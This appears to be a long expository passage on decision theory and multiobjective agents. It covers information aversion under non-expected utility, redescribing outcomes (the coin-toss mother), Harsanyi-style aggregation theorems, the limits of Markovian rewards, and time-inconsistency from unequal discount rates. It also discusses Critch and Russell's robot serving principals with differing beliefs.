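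| What the agency knows | Deliver to the nearest village | Share | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the port | (3,3), score 3 | (2,2), score 2 | Nearest |
| The ship is in the north | (6,0), score 0 | (2,2), score 2 | Share |
| The ship is in the south | (0,6), score 0 | (2,2), score 2 | Share |

If the agency asks where the ship is, it will share the food whatever the answer and score 2. If it doesn't ask, it scores 3. It therefore refuses the free information, and would give up almost a tonne per village to avoid hearing it. An agency that averaged the smaller realised delivery would share the food in any case, so the answer would make no difference to it. A resolute agency could hear the answer and still send everything to the nearest village.

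*Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) shows that every violation of independence leads a decision maker to refuse free information in some situation. The decision maker prefers one lottery to another, but reverses that preference when each is mixed with the same third lottery. Before choosing between the mixtures, she can learn for free whether the third lottery will be the one that counts. She predicts that if she learns it won't be, she will choose the lottery she prefers on its own. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing the mixture she likes less, so she refuses it. Wakker stresses that this doesn't assume dynamic consistency, because she only has to foresee her later choice, not approve of it.

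Commentators question both how widely Wakker's argument applies and its premise that refusing information is a fault. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, points out that Wakker uses a single chance event to settle both mixtures. If a separate event settled each one, the information could reveal which had turned out better, and the decision maker might want it. This limits the situations in which she would refuse information, but Wakker's argument requires only one such situation.

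In the same set of commentaries, the economist David Kelsey describes someone who may carry a gene that causes death at around 40, and who declines a test because they don't want to live with the knowledge until then. Kelsey thinks Wakker has to call this irrational, and would like the rule against refusing information to be derived from something more basic. Wakker answers that the knowledge in this example seems to change how good the person's life is, and that his argument excludes such cases. That reply doesn't cover the relief agency, since the ship's location isn't distressing and the agency refuses to learn it only because it would act on the information.

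As with resolute choice, the agency's behaviour is easier to defend if the problem recurs. If a hundred ships arrive, sending each cargo to the nearest village gives each village about 300 tonnes in total, while sharing every cargo gives each village 200. An agency that can't stop itself from sharing once it knows a ship's port is therefore right to avoid learning the port.

In *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, Schlee partly defends people who violate independence. He proves that they never refuse perfect information, which removes all uncertainty, if their preferences satisfy a weak dominance axiom. Roughly, under this axiom, one lottery is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good in every case. People with Allais preferences over money can accept this axiom, since they still prefer more money to less whatever happens.

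The relief agency can't use this defence, because learning the ship's location would give it perfect information and it still refuses to learn it. Wherever the ship is, the agency prefers the result of sharing to that of delivering to the nearest village, but before it knows the port it prefers the policy of delivering to the nearest village. This violates dominance. Any agent that applies a continuous u with non-linear preferences to expected totals will violate dominance in some case, because any vector can be a sure result, and dominance then requires the same linearity as independence.

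## Redescribing outcomes so that expected utility still applies

The relief agency violates dominance only if six tonnes for the northern village is the same outcome whether or not the southern village had an equal chance of getting them. Many philosophers would deny that it is the same outcome. In their view, apparent violations of expected utility theory arise because the descriptions of the outcomes leave out something the agent cares about, and these violations disappear once that is included.

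### One treat and two children

In Machina's example, a mother has two children, A and B, and one treat that she can't divide. She is indifferent between giving it to A and giving it to B, but prefers tossing a coin to either option. An agent has the same preferences if it treats each child's share as an objective and scores each option by the smaller of the two expected totals. Giving the treat to A yields (1,0) and giving it to B yields (0,1), which both score 0, while the coin toss has expected totals of (½,½) and scores ½.

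The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case in 1967 against John Harsanyi's utilitarianism, which adds up people's expected utilities. Since one child gets the treat under every option, Harsanyi has to rank all three equally. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both children a chance.

Suppose the mother tosses the coin and A wins. Before the toss, she preferred tossing to giving A the treat, so if she evaluated her options afresh, she would toss again. A trader who charged for each toss could then exploit her repeatedly. In Machina's example, the mother refuses to toss again because she has already held a fair toss.

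The mother's refusal to hold another toss makes sense if we treat "A gets the treat after winning a fair toss" and "A gets the treat without a toss" as different outcomes. Suppose the first has a utility of 1.5 and the second a utility of 1, with the same values for B. The toss then has an expected utility of 1.5. Preferring it no longer violates independence, because it is a mixture of two outcomes that each have a utility of 1.5, and both differ from giving a child the treat without a toss. After A wins, giving A the treat has a utility of 1.5, so the mother has no reason to pay for another toss as long as she remembers the first.

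Bradley and Stefánsson suggest where the extra value comes from. They think that a chance of getting something can be valuable in itself, and that for many goods each further increase in the chance is worth less than the one before. For example, suppose that a quarter-chance of the treat is worth 0.45, a half-chance 0.75, a three-quarter chance 0.9 and certainty 1. The mother's policies then compare as follows:

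| What the mother does | Chances for A and B | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the treat to A | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Tosses once and keeps to the result | ½ and ½ | 1.5 |
| Tosses again if A wins, but not if B wins | ¼ and ¾ | 1.35 |
| Tosses, then gives the treat to A regardless | 1 and 0 | 1 |

The mother would favour B if she tossed again only when A won. Tossing again whoever won would keep the chances equal, but she would gain nothing from the second toss and lose whatever it cost.

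Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a harder case with three people. A decision maker can either give a good to R or toss a coin to decide between B and G, with a small cost to the winner. Once the coin has landed, giving the good to R would avoid that cost, which would be a better result. A naive decision maker would toss the coin and then give the good to R. A sophisticated one would foresee this and give it to R without a toss. Bradley and Stefánsson think that someone who values chances would toss the coin and keep to the result, because overriding it would take away the benefit that the toss had given B and G.

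On this theory, not every coin toss is worth holding. If the winner loses part of the good because of the toss, and this loss reduces the value of a chance in proportion, then given the numbers above, the toss is worth holding only if the winner loses less than a third of the good.

### Utilities that depend on facts

Critics of geometric rationality have made a similar proposal for Alice and Bob, the couple who settle on Atlanta if Bob doesn't get a job in California. They would give the couple a single utility function that depends on whether Bob gets the offer. For example, it might use Bob's scores if he gets the offer, so that California scores 10, and Alice's if he doesn't, so that Atlanta scores 7 and Boston 4. The couple make the same choices as before and refuse to pay a penny to switch to Boston, but they now maximise expected utility. The critics find this more natural because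 the couple care about events rather than probabilities.

However, a couple whose utility depends only on whether the offer came would behave differently from the geometric-mean couple if the probabilities changed. Under the geometric mean, Atlanta is fair to Bob because he had an 80% chance of a job. If his chance had been only 10%, the policy of falling back on Boston would have scored 4.69 and the policy of falling back on Atlanta 3.57, so the geometric-mean couple would have chosen Boston. Their choice switches when Bob's chance is about 48%. The other couple would choose Atlanta in both cases. To reproduce the geometric-mean couple's behaviour, the description of the outcome would have to include how likely the offer had been.

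### The emptiness objection

One can redescribe any agent that scores expected totals in this way. Let an outcome consist of the realised total **x** together with **m**, the expected total of the policy that produced it, and define

$$U(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{m})=u(\mathbf{m})$$

Every run of a policy has the same **m**, so the policy's expected utility is u(**m**), which the agent already used to rank policies. In the coin-toss example with the minimum, the agent refuses to swap (4,0) for (1,1) after heads, as a resolute agent does, but it now counts as an expected-utility maximiser.

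This redescription seems to make expected utility apply too easily. The realised total has no effect on U, and averaging U over runs changes nothing because U is the same in every run. The policy has therefore been fully evaluated before expected utility theory is applied.

Worse, a similar redescription can defend any behaviour. For any policy, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history it can produce and 0 to every other history. The policy then has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible. The naive agent that pays nine fees for coin tosses would count as wanting to pay them. If outcomes can include anything, no behaviour violates the axioms, and nobody can be sure that an agent has paid for nothing.

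In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) find versions of this objection among decision theorists of the 1960s and 1970s. Howard Raiffa complained that once the outcomes in the Allais paradox are redescribed, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky thought that without limits on redescription, the theory would be empty both as a description of behaviour and as a guide to it.

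Baccelli and Mongin add that redescription usually saves an axiom only by making it inapplicable. In the Allais paradox, defenders of expected utility distinguish winning nothing with regret from winning nothing without it. The two choices then no longer share a structure, so the axiom neither rules out nor supports the usual answers. The redescription is also incomplete, because someone who plays safe might regret missing the larger prize. Baccelli and Mongin find that formal theories of regret and disappointment, used in place of this informal story, can preserve the axiom or reproduce the Allais choices, but not both.

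Bradley and Stefánsson's account of the mother is better in this respect. Their assumption about the value of chances explains both why she tosses the coin and why she doesn't toss it again, so the account would be wrong about a mother who kept tossing.

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, accepts that any behaviour can maximise expected utility and sees nothing wrong with this. For any behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way, and such an agent does well by its own standards. Schwarz thinks the dispute is largely verbal. Economists define utility over material goods because they want to predict what people will buy, while philosophers want a general account of how to pursue any goal. This is a reasonable defence of expected utility theory as a framework, but it means that we can't use the theory to judge whether a preference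 for coin tosses is a mistake.

### Limits on what counts as a different outcome

Most defenders of redescription want some limit on it. The philosopher John Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The mother passes this test if fairness is a good reason to prefer one way of giving out the treat over another. The agent that wants to pay nine fees presumably fails, because the fees bring it nothing that would justify the preference.

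One problem with Broome's test is that a reason that could justify an agent's behaviour may not be the agent's own. Suppose another mother tosses the coin only because she finds it exciting. Fairness would justify her first toss, but it isn't her reason, and she might well want to toss again. The philosopher James Dreier raised this kind of objection, which suggests looking at what the agent actually prefers. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the proposed limits, although it can be hard to apply. A mother can easily say whether it matters to her that the toss was fair, but someone who makes the Allais choices may not recognise the regret that a theorist has written into the outcomes.

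Relying on actual preferences has the opposite fault of allowing too many distinctions between outcomes, since an agent might really like paying fees. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses a stricter rule, close to Broome's, on which two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. Gustafsson needs such a rule because an agent could otherwise escape a pump by refusing to pay for a contract "when I could have kept it for free", while still being willing to pay for it in other circumstances. He thinks rationality doesn't allow an agent to care about that difference.

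Detailed descriptions can also make it impossible to construct a money pump. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look circular, but the person feels like a coward for staying at home only when the alternative is mountaineering, so staying at home can be treated as two different outcomes. If we describe one of these as "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome", a trader can never offer a choice between it and mountaineering.

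Gustafsson's solution is to describe the outcome by the feature the person may reasonably care about, in this case cowardice. A trader could then, at least in principle, offer the person mountaineering or staying at home without being a coward. Similarly, the mother should care about whether the procedure was fair, not about the particular coin. If she would pay for a coin toss but not for an equally fair draw of straws, redescribing the outcomes wouldn't excuse her.

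Schwarz rejects both Broome's and Gustafsson's rules. Someone who irrationally prefers x to y will still choose x and pay to get it, so a utility function that must score the two equally misdescribes this person. Schwarz would give x the higher score and criticise the desire itself. But criticising desires takes as much judgement about what is worth caring about as limiting outcomes does. A money pump can't supply that judgement, because we can't tell whether the mother gained anything by paying for a first toss until we have decided whether fair chances matter.

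The case for redescription therefore depends on what the objectives are. If they are the interests of two children or two villages, an agent can reasonably care about who had a chance of what. This reason doesn't apply to a traffic controller that balances delay against throughput, because neither can be treated unfairly. If a coin toss leaves the controller with very low throughput, the fact that the toss might have gone the other way doesn't make the result any better. The controller might still keep to its policy because it expects to face the same toss every day, but then it can just count what it receives on the other days.

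### Comparison with resolute choice

The redescribed mother and a resolute mother both toss once and keep to the result. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that whether such a mother violates separability depends on how outcomes are described. She violates it if an outcome records only who gets the treat, because her choice then depends on a toss that is already over, but she satisfies it, at least formally, if the outcome includes the chances each child had. *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson 2015) develops a decision theory that uses the richer description, so the value of what happens can depend on what might have happened instead.

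In *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, Verbeek objects that consequentialism is purely forward-looking and therefore incompatible with outcomes that mention fairness. Verbeek therefore rejects consequentialist principles as requirements of rationality, since they would also exclude guilt and regret. On this view, the mother is rational, but redescribing the outcomes is the wrong way to show it.

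Redescription has an advantage over some versions of resolute choice, because it answers the objection that the agent chooses against its own preference. When A has won, the mother wants to give A the treat. But this helps only agents that care about the added feature. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) notes that someone might care only about money and still make the Allais choices. Adding regret to the outcomes would misdescribe that person, whereas a resolute agent can keep to its plan without any such feeling.

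The paper argues that pump arguments fail in any case. If an agent values lotteries for their own sake, its choices in a pump may serve its ends. If it values them only for their possible outcomes, it can avoid the loss without giving up its non-separable preferences.

The two approaches lead to the same behaviour if the outcome includes the expected total of the whole policy. They can lead to different behaviour if it includes less, as they do for Alice and Bob when the chance of a job is small. They also differ in McClennen's version of the Allais problem, where a resolute agent that reaches the choice takes the gamble on 2,500 dollars, as it planned. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, an agent that wants to avoid risk or regret should take the sure 2,400 dollars, because having survived one chance event doesn't make the next one less risky. They think it should plan to do this from the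 start, even though it would choose the gamble if it had to decide before any of the uncertainty was resolved.

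## Whether weighted sums avoid the problem: aggregation theorems and unequal discount rates

As we saw, an agent that adds up two objectives with weights of ½ refuses the trades in the coin-toss pump without resolute choice or redescribed outcomes. But an agent that cares about fairness has reasons to reject the premises of John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which seems to make linear aggregation the only rational option. Even a weighted sum can also lead to preference reversals if the agent discounts its objectives at different rates.

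### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi asked how a group's preferences should depend on those of its members. For an agent with several objectives, each objective plays the part of a member. The theorem has three premises:

- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the expected value of some utility function Vᵢ represents them.
- The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
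- Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group ranks any lottery p by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities, plus a constant:

$$V(p)=c+\sum_i w_i V_i(p)$$

To see why, we can list the members' expected utilities for each lottery as a vector. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same vector get the same group score, so the score depends only on the vector. Mixing two lotteries averages their vectors, and it also averages their scores because the group satisfies the axioms. The score must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant, since any function that preserves averages has this form.

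The premises allow zero and negative weights. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) keeps Pareto indifference in this weak form so that a group can want the opposite of what a sociopath wants. To make every weight positive, we can also assume that the group prefers an option whenever some members prefer it and the rest are indifferent.

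### Fair results or fair prospects

Suppose each member's utility is simply the amount of one objective. An agent with a non-linear u must then give up one of Harsanyi's premises, and which one depends on where it applies u:

| How the agent scores an option | (1,1) for sure | Fair toss between (4,0) and (0,4) | Premise it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weights ½ and ½ | 1 | 2 | None |
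| Minimum of realised totals | 1 | 0 | Pareto indifference |
| Minimum of expected totals | 1 | 2 | Independence |

The agent that scores realised totals takes the sure (1,1), although the toss has a higher expected total on both objectives, (2,2). If the objectives are the interests of two people who each want as much as possible on average, both would choose the toss, and the agent overrules them because the toss is certain to leave one of them with nothing. The agent that scores expected totals also chooses the toss, but it violates independence and so faces the money pumps described earlier. The weighted sum avoids both problems because it gives no weight to how the amounts are distributed, which is what Diamond objected to in Harsanyi's utilitarianism.

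The conflict between fair results and fair prospects is sharpest when the choice is made only once. If the choice recurs often, the results of the coin tosses even out, so an agent that applies the minimum to its totals over all the choices would also toss a coin.

Harsanyi's theorem also allows some aversion to inequality, because it requires linearity in utilities, not in amounts. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of what they receive. An even chance of 4 units is then worth ½ × 2 = 1 to them, the same as 1 unit for sure, so both people are indifferent between the toss and the sure (1,1). An agent that adds up the square roots is also indifferent. It satisfies all three premises and still prefers (2,2) to (4,0), because an extra unit adds more utility for someone who has less.

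The minimum can't arise from a sum of separate utilities, because it makes the value of giving one person another unit depend on how much the other person has. A weighted sum of utilities therefore suits a designer who wants an agent to favour the worse-off only because they gain more from each unit, but not one who thinks inequality is bad in itself.

### What a single reward can express

In standard reinforcement learning, a designer describes the task with a scalar Markovian reward, a single number that depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for this setting. In an environment with several reward functions, Jᵢ(π) denotes the expected discounted total of reward i under policy π, and a multiobjective criterion is any rule that ranks all policies by these totals. Skalse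 and Abate show that a single reward function, with the same environment and discount factor, can produce the same ranking only if the criterion ranks policies by a weighted sum of the Jᵢ.

The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later visits. Every Jᵢ is linear in these frequencies, and so is the total of the single reward. If the single reward reproduces the ranking, it must give equal totals to any two policies that have the same J₁, J₂ and so on. A linear function that changes only when at least one of several other linear functions changes must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant. Harsanyi's own theorem isn't enough here, because it assumes a finite set of outcomes and considers every lottery over them. An endless run can unfold in infinitely many ways, and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over these.

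The minimum therefore has no equivalent single reward unless one objective is the lowest under every policy. Apart from degenerate cases, the same is true of maximising one total while keeping another above a threshold, and of counting how many thresholds a policy meets. It is even true of strict priority, which satisfies independence but violates continuity.

This result concerns whole rankings of policies. If a designer wants only to make a particular stationary, deterministic policy optimal, some Markovian reward will always do it. Suppose an agent chooses once among (3,3), (4,0), (0,4) and (1.5,1.5), or randomises:

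| Policy | Minimum of expected totals | Weighted sum, weights ½ and ½ |
|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | 3 | 3 |
| Fair toss between (4,0) and (0,4) | 2 | 2 |
| (1.5,1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (4,0) | 0 | 2 |

The weighted sum and the minimum both rank (3,3) first, but the weighted sum ranks (4,0) above (1.5,1.5) and the minimum ranks it below. Skalse and Abate think the whole ranking matters because a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. If an algorithm trained on the weighted sum missed (3,3) here, it would settle for (4,0) over (1.5,1.5).

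Skalse and Abate explain their result by saying that the best choice under the minimum may depend on which rewards the agent has already received, whereas a Markovian reward always has an optimal stationary policy. That explanation fits realised totals better than the expected totals in their theorem. In White's example, tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between (3,0) and (0,3) gives an expected total of (15,15). This policy is stationary, and no other policy has a higher minimum of expected totals, so the obstacle for expected totals is the non-linearity of the minimum rather than a need for memory.

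### Work, play and an agent that never starts working

Skalse and Abate assume that every reward has the same discount factor. Pitis drops this assumption and shows that a plain sum of two objectives can then make an agent abandon its plans, even when there is no uncertainty and u is linear.

The agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and the agent discounts play by a factor of 0.5 per day. A day of work is worth 0.3, and the agent discounts work by a factor of only 0.9, because its benefits come later anyway. Adding the two discounted totals gives these scores:

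| Plan | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The agent therefore decides to play today and work from tomorrow. Seen from today, tomorrow's play is worth 0.25 and tomorrow's work 0.27. But when tomorrow arrives, play is worth 0.5 again and work 0.3. If the agent replans every day, it puts off work each time and plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

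Foresight doesn't help if the agent knows which day is the last. It will play on that day, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. Its choice the day before doesn't change this, so it plays then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. A resolute agent would play once and then work.

A trader can exploit the reversal with offers like those that worked against the minimum of expected totals. Suppose the agent is due to play both today and tomorrow. The trader offers to have the agent work tomorrow instead, for a fee that reduces the value of today's play by 0.01. The agent accepts because the change is worth 0.02 to it. The next day, the trader offers to let it play after all, for a fee that reduces the value of that day's play by 0.1. Play is still worth 0.4 after the fee, compared with 0.3 for work, so the agent accepts again. It plays on both days, as it would have without the trades,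 but the fees have made each day's play less valuable.

An agent with foresight would refuse the opening offer, but the trader can still exploit it. Suppose the agent is due to work tomorrow and knows that the trader will then offer to let it play for the fee of 0.1. It predicts that it would accept. Today it values working tomorrow at 0.27 and playing instead at 0.20, so it will pay up to 0.07 now to keep the trader away, even though it could work tomorrow for free by refusing the offer.

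### Why fixed weights cannot be consistent

Pitis generalises the example into an impossibility theorem. It concerns an agent that combines several objectives, each of which has preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are dynamically consistent. The combined preferences would have to meet these conditions:

- They satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- They are dynamically consistent: the agent prefers one continuation to another before taking an action if and only if it still does after taking it.
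- They satisfy Pareto indifference.
- They exist for every possible set of individual preferences, and every objective makes some difference to them.

No combined preferences meet all four conditions if the agent has at least three policies to compare, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

The proof computes the same quantity in two ways. Take two continuations that the agent could follow after today's action, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in their value, as measured tomorrow by each objective. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent combines objectives with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. If we discount each difference back to today and then combine them, we get the left-hand side below. If we combine them tomorrow and then discount the result by the agent's overall factor γ, we get the right-hand side:

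$$w_1\gamma_1D_1+w_2\gamma_2D_2=\gamma\,(w_1D_1+w_2D_2)$$

Dynamic consistency requires the two sides to be equal for every pair of continuations. Pitis shows how to mix policies so that two continuations have equal value under the first objective but not under the second. This makes D₁ zero, so the equation reduces to γ₂ = γ. Another mixture makes D₂ zero instead and gives γ₁ = γ. Both objectives must therefore have the same discount factor, but the theorem was meant to cover objectives with different discount factors.

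One response is to insist that a single discount rate is correct and apply it to everything. Pitis mentions this possibility and leaves it open. It would restore consistency but override the preferences the agent was supposed to combine. A household robot that serves a patient wife and an impatient husband would have to treat at least one of them as mistaken about what they want.

### Weights that depend on history

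The proof assumes that the same weights apply at every point. Pitis traces this to an assumption that what has already happened doesn't affect the agent's preferences about the future. Without it, the agent can be consistent by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step:

$$w_i(\text{after the step})\;\propto\;\gamma_i\,w_i(\text{before the step})$$

In the example, both weights start at 1. On the second day, the weight is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so a day of play scores 0.25 and a day of work 0.27. The agent gave them the same values the day before, so it still chooses work, as planned. The rule determines only the ratio between the weights, not the agent's overall discount factor. Pitis regards the choice of that factor as an open normative question.

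Pitis adds one number per objective to the state to track the accumulated discounting, so the agent doesn't have to remember its whole history. When the discount factors are constant, as they are here, the agent only needs to know the current time step, but when they depend on its states and actions, it needs the running product of each objective's discount factors.

Using a weighted sum therefore does not remove the need for memory. Like an agent that scores realised totals, the linear agent needs an augmented state, and its preferences reverse if it loses the record. An agent that maximises the minimum of its realised totals is dynamically consistent if it keeps its record, whereas an agent that adds up work and play each morning without tracking the date is inconsistent.

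### How long the first plan should last

The repair makes the agent follow its first day's preferences on every later day. After ten days, the weight of play relative to work has fallen to about 0.003 of its starting value, and it keeps falling. If the agent evaluated its options afresh on any later day, it would favour one day of play, but under the repair it never plays again. Pitis doubts that this is desirable when preferences change, or when it would bind one generation to its ancestors' preferences.

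Treating all days alike also has a drawback, because it rules out an improvement that lowers no day's score. The best policy that is the same every day is to work forever, which scores 3.00. Playing on the first day and working from then on raises the first day's score to 3.20 and leaves every later day's score at 3.00.

Pitis proposes two compromises. One is to let the agent commit for a fixed number of steps and then reset the weights. Playing once and working for the next 30 days already scores about 3.09 on the first day, whatever happens afterwards, so the first day's self gives up little by losing control later. However, the agent plays again at every reset.

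The other compromise, "historical discounting", lets the influence of past preferences fade gradually. The agent keeps a factor yᵢ for each objective and updates it after each step:

$$y_i\;\leftarrow\;\eta\,y_i\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma}+(1-\eta)\,w_i$$

Here wᵢ is the weight the agent's current preferences give to objective i. If η is 1, the agent keeps to its first plan, and if η is 0, it starts afresh at every step.

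Pitis tests this on a version of the example in which preferences change. Over the first ten steps, the agent gradually stops caring about immediate play and comes to value occasional play, which it discounts by the same factor as work. The best behaviour depends on η as follows:

| η | Best behaviour | Score by the first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 or 0.30 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
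| 0.50 | Play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Play once, work for 23 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1.00 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the loss measured by the first day's preferences is only 0.002, and the new preference for occasional play eventually prevails. However, the agent is only approximately consistent. Suppose its preferences had stayed fixed, with an overall discount factor of 0.9. The factor for play would then settle at about 0.044, compared with 1 for work. An ordinary day of play would never tempt the agent, but if it could have a day of play worth about 14 to 25 times the usual amount, it would plan the day before to work and then change its mind. A trader could still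 exploit it, but only with unusually attractive offers.

### Groups with different discount rates

Economists had found the same difficulty in groups whose members differ in patience. Stéphane Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows that a group's preferences can respect those of its members, ignore the past and be consistent over time only if the members' utilities are additive and the group ranks options by a linear combination of them. The group's preferences can also be stationary, meaning that postponing two options equally never changes their order, only if all the members share one constant discount rate.

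*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives the example of a couple who consume everything jointly. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience one of 0.8. If they add up their utilities, 10 units today score 20 and 15 units tomorrow score 19.5, so they take the 10 units. If both options are delayed by a day, the scores are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait. Neither would reverse a preference like this when choosing alone. Jackson and Yariv prove that weighted sums of utilities always have this bias towards the present when people's discount factors differ. In a large population with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum reproduces hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often use to describe impulsive individuals.

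They also prove that no other way of combining utilities does better. If a collective utility function respects unanimous preferences and is time-consistent in their sense, it must use the discount factor of one member, and if all the members have different discount factors, that member is a dictator. The following numbers, based on one of their examples, show why a compromise discount factor fails. Three people score three streams of consumption by their discounted sums:

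| Discount factor | Stream A: 10, 10, 10 | Stream B: 11, 4, 16 | Stream C: 12, 4, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| ½ | 17.5 | 17 | 17.25 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 | 29 |

Suppose a group contains only the people with discount factors of 0 and 1, and uses their average, ½. Both members prefer B to A, but the group prefers A to B.

Voting doesn't solve the problem either. If all three people vote, a majority prefers B to A, another prefers C to B, and another prefers A to C. These circular preferences expose the group to the pumps that worked against the job candidate. So a group that tries to avoid preference reversals by not adding utilities can become exploitable in another way.

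Jackson and Yariv's conclusion that collective choice must be time-inconsistent depends on what they mean by consistency. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, distinguish three properties:

- Time consistency: a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.
- Time invariance: the group ranks future streams in the same way whatever the date.
- Stationarity: judged on a single date, postponing two streams equally doesn't change their order.

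Any two of time consistency, time invariance and stationarity imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines time invariance with stationarity, so a group can fail it and still keep to its plans. Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum is time-consistent if and only if each member's weight changes in proportion to that member's discount factor raised to the power of the date. Pitis later derived the same rule for agents with several objectives.

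The same distinction affects how to read Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, in which people chose on behalf of groups whose members had different assigned discount factors. About three quarters of the choosers were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal point out that the subjects made only one-off choices between complete streams. They could not start a plan and then abandon it, so the experiments provide evidence against stationarity but little evidence about dynamic consistency.

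Whether the weights ought to change is an ethical question. Millner and Heal illustrate it with twins who inherit a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers. A planner with fixed weights, looking only at the future, would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. A planner whose weights follow the discount factors would let Bertha keep her savings, because Ada has already had her share.

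That argument is convincing for a fixed group of people who were all there at the start. It is weaker for successive generations deciding how fast to extract a country's oil, since people born later never agreed to the original weights. Millner and Heal think fixed weights may describe what such generations will do, but they don't claim this would be right.

### Principals who disagree about the facts

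Weights may also have to change when an agent serves people with different beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting the cake evenly gives each 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

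A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out the policy. If Alice's share of the weight is above ⅔, the robot gives her the whole cake whatever its colour. If it is below ⅓, Bob gets the whole cake, and in between they split it. At exactly ⅓ or ⅔ the robot is indifferent between two of these divisions, but Critch and Russell show that no way of breaking the ties gives both people 27.

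A weighted sum still works if the robot uses it to choose a policy before seeing anything. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, each calculated from that principal's own beliefs. To follow such a policy, the robot must multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to the robot's observations. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so Alice gets the cake. When the principals share the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal, so the relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

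Critch had derived this rule earlier, in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple agent that follows it. They describe the agent's behaviour as settling a bet, since whoever predicts better gets more of what they want.

The rules for discounting and for beliefs fit together. Write Γᵢ(h) for the discounting that objective i has accumulated over a history h, and Pᵢ(h) for the probability that its owner gave to the observations in h. An agent that keeps to its original weighted sum uses the weights

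$$w_i(h)\;\propto\;w_i\,\Gamma_i(h)\,P_i(h)$$

These weights stay fixed on every history only if all the objectives have the same discount factors and beliefs. Otherwise the agent has to keep a record, and it may have to choose actions that its original weights would no longer favour. Once the robot sees a red cake, giving all of it to Alice produces a total utility of 30, while splitting it would produce 40, so an agent that evaluated the options afresh with equal weights would split it. The robot instead sticks to the bet, as a resolute agent would, because it made the bet when the cake could still have been green. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the principals must also be willing to uphold the agreement after one of them has lost.

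Pitis questions whether an agent should honour such bets when it knows more than the people it serves. Suppose the robot knows that red and green are equally likely. By its probabilities, the bet gives Alice and Bob an expected 15 each, while splitting the cake would give them 20 each for certain. Both want the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the cake, and Pitis would rather bring their beliefs together before combining their preferences.

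## What multiobjective learning algorithms do in practice

Whether a trained agent keeps to its plans depends on its learning algorithm as well as its preferences. Designers rarely decide explicitly between naive, sophisticated and resolute choice. How the algorithm estimates the value of an action largely determines which of the three the agent will resemble.

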